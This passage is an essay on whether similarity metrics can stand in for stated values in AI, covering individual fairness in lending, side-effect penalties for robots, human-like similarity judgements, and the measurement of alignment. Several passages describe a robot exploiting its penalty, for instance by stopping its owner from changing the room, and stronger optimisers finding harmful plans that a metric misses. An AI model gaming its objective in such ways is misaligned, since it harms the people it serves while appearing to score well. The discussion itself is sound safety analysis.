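The strongest defence of Peterson's method is that people may find it easier to compare cases than to state principles or utilities, and may agree more about the comparisons. Few people could say how many minutes of delay are worth a one-in-a-million risk of injury, but most can tell that a new case resembles *Challenger*. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with a US commission on research ethics in the 1970s, reported that its members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. Common-law judges have also worked from precedents for centuries without settling on an ethical theory.

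This defence doesn't require the measure to be value-free. If people's moral knowledge consists mainly of judgements about cases, asking about cases is a sensible way to collect it, and a designer who starts from a utility function may miss much of what people care about.

The 2020 study supports only part of the defence. Students with no training in the five principles produced a stable shared map, which suggests that people can make these comparisons. But the students showed no sign of agreeing more about similarity than about principles. Pairs of students correlated at .23 to .29 on similarity, while kappa for the choice of principle was .44 to .47. These figures don't refute the defence, because the two statistics aren't directly comparable and the students chose from a ready-made list of principles. In a fair test, one group would compare cases, a second would write down principles and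 a third would assign utilities. The test would then measure which group's answers gave the most consistent advice about new cases.

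## Similarity metrics as substitutes for stated values in AI

Peterson's map of moral cases is one of several attempts in AI to use a similarity measure in place of stated values. A bank's software might count as fair if it treats similar applicants alike, and a household robot might count as careful if it leaves a room much as it found it. Other researchers train AI systems to match people's judgements of similarity, hoping this will help the systems learn human values.

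Critics argue that the metric inherits the difficulty it was supposed to remove:

1. The designer defines good behaviour by a distance.
2. If two distances disagree about a pair of things, they will usually disagree about whether some behaviour is good.
3. Choosing between the distances therefore means deciding whether that behaviour is good.
4. So whoever specifies the distance has to settle the questions that a statement of values would have settled.

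Some AI safety researchers conclude from this that anyone who has reduced a hard problem to finding the right distance metric should ask whether the new problem is any easier.

The fourth step is too strong, because distances can contain less information than stated values. Suppose a designer values three outcomes of a car journey at 10 (nobody hurt), 8 (a bruise) and 0 (a death), and defines the distance between two outcomes as the difference in their values. The distances are 2, 8 and 10. Someone with the reverse values, who scores the death at 10, the bruise at 2 and the safe journey at 0, would get the same distances, so the distances alone don't tell us which outcomes are good. But if the designer adds one reference point, such as "stay as close as possible to nobody being hurt", the distances determine the whole ranking. How much the designer avoids deciding about values therefore depends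 on what the method uses besides the distances.

### Fairness as treating similar people alike

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that software classifies people fairly if it treats similar people similarly. They call the software M. It gives each person x a probability for each outcome, such as a 90% chance of a loan. Fairness then requires, for every two people x and y,

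D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, and D is the distance between their chances of each outcome. With only two outcomes, approval and refusal, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Mathematicians call this requirement a Lipschitz condition.

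Suppose two people apply for a loan. The bank scores their repayment records and incomes from 0 to 1, and their postcodes as 1 for the north of the city or 0 for the south.

| | Repayment record | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

We use the weighted city-block distance, give postcode a weight w, and split the remaining weight equally between the other two respects. The distance between Ana and Ben is then 0.05 + 0.95w. The bank wants to give Ana a 90% chance of approval and Ben a 60% chance.

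| Weight on postcode | Distance | Lowest chance allowed for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 47% |

The bank's plan is unfair if the metric gives neighbourhood a weight of 0 or 0.2, and fair if the weight is 0.4. Dwork and colleagues say that their condition prevents redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to particular neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of colour. But the condition prevents redlining only if whoever sets the metric gives neighbourhood little weight.

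The bank might defend giving postcode a high weight on epistemic grounds, since it may help predict who repays. But if lenders refused loans in the south for decades, people there had less chance to build savings, and postcode may predict repayment partly for that reason. The bank can use data to measure how well postcode predicts repayment, but whether it may use the prediction is a moral question.

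Leaving postcode out of the data isn't enough either, because other data can reveal it. Dwork and colleagues call this a redundant encoding and mention a study that predicted whether men were gay from their friends on Facebook. The bank could similarly infer an address from where someone shops. The fairness condition has an advantage over deleting a column because it limits the result whichever data the bank used.

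Dwork and colleagues call their approach normative and admit that justifying the metric is one of its hardest parts. Ideally the metric would capture who is truly similar, but they expect that in practice it will be society's best current approximation, which should be public and open to revision. A regulator might impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The bank then chooses the rule that suits it best among those that satisfy the condition. The method therefore moves the value judgement from the bank to a public body, where people can argue about it. This has some benefit, even if it doesn't make the judgement any easier.

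### What the fairness metric leaves out

The metric also leaves many decisions open. Dwork and colleagues point out that two advertisers could use the same metric of creditworthiness, one to reach people with good credit and the other people with bad credit. A bank that refuses everybody also meets the condition that similar people be treated similarly, since all its applicants have the same chance.

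Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. In his example, a university's software treats similar applicants similarly by rejecting everyone, but the capable ones can reasonably complain. The similarity metric doesn't include the judgement that capable people deserve a place, so someone has to add it separately.

Fleisher's main objection is that the metric presupposes judgements about what is fair. He compares two universities whose software takes race into account. At one, the software learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and the preference predicts success accurately because racism holds black students back on campus and in the job market. At the other, the admissions office adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a black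 applicant with 1250 counts as close to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can find a metric under which it treats similar people similarly, so we can't determine which metric is fair from the idea of similarity alone.

This argument is convincing against anyone who defines fairness as similar treatment. Fleisher himself accepts that a metric may still be useful for collecting fairness judgements in one place, where a computer can check thousands of decisions against them.

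He also argues that for some tasks no metric can exist. An admissions committee can't choose between two applicants with the same grades and test scores: Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. Suppose Alice is the ideal applicant and indecision means equal distance from her. Then Claire is as far from Alice after the retake as before, since both distances equal Bridget's. But Claire's higher score brings her closer to Alice, which is a contradiction.

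The argument depends on treating indecision as equal distance, but the fairness condition only limits how far two people's chances may differ, so it doesn't need distances that exact. A committee that can't rank Bridget and Claire could still agree that their chances should be within five points of each other.

### Learning the fairness metric from people

Designers who don't know the right metric could ask people. Dwork and colleagues suggested consulting a panel of experts about pairs of individuals, and later researchers have tried to learn metrics from human judges. One obstacle is the number of pairs, since 10,000 applicants make almost 50 million. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) says that no method based on a sample of distances can guarantee fairness for every pair, because the judges might have given any answer about a pair they weren't shown. The paper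 therefore aims for a weaker guarantee that a designer can still prove.

Fleisher worries that the judges may share a bias. If they do, adding more judges would make the metric more stable but not fairer. The same is true of the averaged moral ratings in Peterson's method.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested whether people's judgements could determine which respects matter when comparing people. They used an AI model to predict which defendants in Maryland would be arrested again for a violent offence. They picked 14 pairs of real defendants with very similar criminal records, and told 234 participants that the model had rated one of each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. A control group saw only the criminal records. Three other groups also saw the defendants' race, age or sex. If participants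 who saw a feature found the different ratings fairer than the control group did, this would suggest that the feature made the two defendants seem less alike.

| Shown besides criminal record | Ratings of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.0% |
| Race | 55.9% |
| Age | 58.5% |
| Sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The control group's answers also fit the theory poorly. By the principle that similar people should get similar results, most participants should have called the different ratings unfair, but slightly more than half called them fair. Either the participants didn't see the pairs as similar enough or they didn't accept the principle.

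Nguyen and colleagues then decided, on legal and moral grounds, that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. To support this, they imagine two defendants who differ only in race, with the black defendant rated high-risk and the white one low-risk. They expect nearly everyone to call that unfair. A metric that included race might place the two too far apart for the difference in ratings to count as unfair. Here a judgement about fairness determined the metric, as we would expect from the inheritance argument.

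Auditors also have to choose a tolerance, the largest distance at which two people still count as similar. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), a main cause of inconsistent results is that most research tries to improve the distance measure and leaves the tolerance under-specified or dependent on the method. If postcode has a weight of 0.2, Ana and Ben are 0.24 apart. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.3 would compare them and might find discrimination, while one with a tolerance of 0.1 would not compare them.

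### Penalties for side effects

Suppose someone asks a robot to carry a box across a room, and the quickest route knocks over a vase. The robot's designer could list everything it mustn't damage, but she is sure to forget something. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed a more general remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

score = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the world before the robot acts, s is the state afterwards, and λ is the weight of the penalty. One problem is that the robot gains by preventing anyone else from changing the room, for example by stopping its owner from making tea. This problem mostly goes away if s is compared not with s₀ but with the state the room would have been in if the robot had done nothing.

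The harder problem is choosing how to measure distance. Suppose the designer counts the particles that end up out of place. A one-kilogram vase contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. Going around it means stirring perhaps two more cubic metres of air, which contain about 5 × 10²⁵ molecules. The detour therefore changes the room more than breaking the vase does, by this count, and a robot that minimizes the count would go through the vase.

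The designer can avoid this by describing the room as a list of objects and leaving out the air. The broken vase then counts only because she put vases on the list, and it counts no more than a broken eggshell unless she gives it a higher weight. By supplying the right list and weights, she has already stated which changes matter.

A system can learn a distance from labelled examples, and this works better than hand-written rules. Programmers have never managed to write down what makes two photographs show the same face, but face-recognition systems learn a distance that puts such photographs close together. They learn it from photographs that people have labelled by person, and there is a fact about who is in each one. To learn a distance between rooms, a system would need people to label which changes they mind. The designer would no longer have to state her values as a formula, but the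 labels would still express somebody's values.

### Keeping options open

Later researchers tried to avoid asking people which changes they mind. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising a robot for making states of the world unreachable. In a simple version, the penalty is the share of all possible states that the robot can't reach now but could if it had done nothing so far.

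For example, a room has eight possible states if we describe it by whether the box is on the left or right, the vase is whole or broken, and the dust on the floor is undisturbed or disturbed. The robot can carry the box back, but it can't mend the vase or put the dust back as it was.

| Action | States still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Move the box | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
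| Disturb the dust | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |

This distinguishes the box from the vase without judging what people care about, since whether the robot can undo a change is a fact. But it treats the vase and the dust alike. To separate them, the designer has to drop dust from the description or give some states more weight.

In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli suggested measuring what a robot could still achieve. Their method gives the robot a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. Randomly generated goals were enough to make agents behave cautiously in small simulated worlds. In 2020 Turner and colleagues got similar results using a single random goal in a more complex game.

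These results count against a strong reading of the inheritance argument, because the agents avoided many side effects even though nobody had told them which ones were bad. A likely reason is that people with very different values all benefit from keeping their options open. For example, a vase is usually more useful in one piece, whatever someone wants to do with it.

But the simulated worlds contained walls, boxes and creatures, and no air or dust, so the designers had already left out most of what doesn't matter. The penalty also depends on what the robot can do, not on what happens to people. A robot that reads its owner's diary and puts it back has made almost nothing unreachable, so the penalty is close to zero. A robot that bakes flour into bread has done something irreversible, but its owner may be delighted. To treat these cases correctly, the designer needs to know that people value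 privacy and may prefer bread to flour.

### Giving machines human similarity judgements

A designer can also use similarity to extend values that people have already stated. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether an AI system learns people's values faster and more safely if it judges the similarity of actions as people do.

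Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another two hundred each scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. They also used 20 language models to obtain similarities between the actions.

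They then gave each model's table of similarities to a simple learning program, which couldn't change it. The program predicted the score of an action from the scores of similar actions it had already tried:

1. In the learning phase, the program made 1,000 choices. Each time it picked one of ten actions, drawn from a set of 25, and received a score close to the human average.
2. In the test phase, it chose among the other 25 actions and received no more training.

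Correlations between the models' similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Programs with more human-like similarities generally did better. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.36 in the learning phase and 0.63 in the test phase. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which more human-like similarities didn't help in the test phase. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the person.

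Another table treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. With this table, a program learning morality chose actions that scored below 50 about 594 times in 1,000 during the learning phase, compared with about 38 times when it used people's similarity ratings. But when the program had to learn the length of the descriptions, the length-based table did better than people's ratings in the learning phase, so human similarity judgements aren't the best for every purpose.

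The evidence on safety is mixed. Among the 20 language models, those with more human-like similarity judgements tended to make slightly more bad choices of moral actions in the learning phase. Wynn and colleagues found that these models chose more actions scoring just under 50 but far fewer scoring near 0.

The similarity ratings didn't replace stated values in this experiment. The program still needed people's scores for the first 25 actions, and the ratings helped it extend those scores to the other 25. Like the ratings in Peterson's studies, they may also have contained some values. Someone may rate stealing a quarter as similar to not paying a taxi driver because both cheat somebody. The test with description length can't rule this out. A better test would be to ask some raters to compare only the subject matter of the actions and see whether their ratings helped as much.

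Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models play the game directly. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, so there was little left for similarity to improve. The models' developers had presumably already trained them on human preferences.

Later work has made models' similarity judgements more human-like on a larger scale, though mostly for objects. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used its answers to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar images. That year, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from AI models and found that the models organised 1,854 everyday objects along dimensions much like those people use. Neither study shows that a system with human-like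 concepts of objects will also group moral cases as people do.

### Whether concepts or values come first

Sunayana Rane and colleagues argued in 2023 that a machine has to share people's concepts before it can infer their values from what they do. Suppose a machine watches a woman throw away sour milk and keep the yoghurt. Her behaviour looks inconsistent if the machine compares foods only by acidity, but if it has the concept of spoiled food, it can infer that she is trying not to get ill.

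People have the concept of spoiled food because they care about not getting ill. A creature that could safely eat anything might have no use for the concept. If a machine needs people's concepts to learn their values, and their values to learn their concepts, it seems unable to start learning either.

A machine can begin with rough versions of both a similarity metric and people's values, and use each to correct the other. Their circular dependence would be a problem only if the machine had to finish learning one before starting on the other. Suppose it compares four actions in two respects and has people's verdicts on three of the actions.

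| Action | Someone loses money | Everyone agreed to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a coin | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| Winning a coin in a bet | 1 | 1 | fine |
| Cutting a sleeping stranger's hair | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| Cutting a friend's hair at her request | 0 | 1 | ? |

With equal weights, the last action is as close to the bet as to the stranger's haircut, so the machine can't predict whether it is fine. But the three verdicts vary with agreement and not with money. If the machine uses this pattern to raise the weight on agreement, the last action becomes closer to the bet than to the haircut, and the machine correctly predicts that it is fine.

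Moral philosophers work in a similar way when they adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other. John Rawls called this reflective equilibrium, and Fleisher notes that the idea came from Goodman.

Learning both together has limits. If both wrong actions in the table had happened at night and the bet by day, the machine could have raised the weight on daylight instead. It would then fit the verdicts equally well but misjudge a haircut given after dark. More verdicts would help, but people have to supply them, and someone must choose whose verdicts to use, since people differ even in their concepts of ordinary animals.

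### Measuring how well a system is aligned

A related circle threatens attempts to measure how well a system's goals match people's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues as follows:

1. To measure how far a system is from its true objective, we have to state that objective in a form a computer can use.
2. What programmers actually write down is a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the true objective.
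3. If we could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the true objective, we could use the measurement to design a better proxy.
4. For complex social and ethical goals we can't do this, so a measure of alignment presupposes the very thing we lack.

LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crime will occur so that police can reduce it. The software learns from arrests, which are a better record of where the police went than of where crimes happened. If a city tests the software against new arrest data, it will score well because the new data is skewed in the same way. LaCroix concludes that degrees of misalignment are impossible in principle to measure for sufficiently complex objectives, and that those who deploy a system should instead weigh the harm its mistakes could do and ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks.

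The argument works against a single number for a system's overall alignment. Producing one requires someone to decide which objectives count and how much, and people affected by the system may disagree. But "impossible in principle" is too strong for partial measures. People can often recognise a bad result even if they couldn't have written down the full objective in advance. A city could survey residents about crimes they never reported, and find that the software overlooks some districts, without first defining everything it wants from its police. The third step describes how engineers normally make progress, by finding and correcting some of a proxy's errors.

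### How much a metric needs

Designers can sometimes choose a metric without getting people to agree on values. Suppose three groups want postcode to have weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which put Ana and Ben 0.05, 0.24 and 0.43 apart. If a regulator uses the smallest distance proposed for each pair, a bank that satisfies the condition satisfies it for all three groups, so they don't have to agree on the right weight or on why neighbourhood matters. The resulting distances may break the triangle inequality, but Dwork and colleagues note that their basic definition doesn't need it.

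The drawback is that the more groups the regulator includes, the more people the bank has to treat almost alike. In the extreme, it has to give everyone the same chance. That protects people from unjustified differences in treatment, but the bank could still reject everyone, as the university does in Fleisher's example.

Another argument against inheritance is that agents with almost any goals could share one metric and still pursue those goals nearly as well. A fisherman who has to use a zoologist's map of the animals can still catch fish, because he can remember where the map misleads him. A powerful AI system should be even better at making such corrections. The argument is plausible when a system uses the metric only to organise what it knows, because the system has separate goals to check the metric against. The argument fails when the metric defines good behaviour. A robot whose only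 reason not to break things is the penalty has no reason to correct a penalty that leaves out the diary.

Errors in a metric of this kind matter more as a system gets better at finding ways to score well. Suppose one plan in a thousand does serious harm that the penalty misses. A robot that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. A robot that considers a million will find about a thousand, and will carry one out if that plan scores even slightly better than every harmless one.

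Image classifiers already show this effect. Researchers searched for a small change to the pixels of a panda photograph that would fool a classifier. They found one that people couldn't see, and the classifier labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99% confidence. The classifier did well on ordinary photographs, and random changes of that size would rarely have fooled it.

The bank in the loan example is also searching, in its case for the most profitable rule that the metric allows. If the regulator mistakenly sets the weight on postcode too high, a careless bank might never notice, but a bank with good software will find every pair of applicants whom the metric places too far apart. It will then treat them as differently as the metric allows wherever that is profitable.
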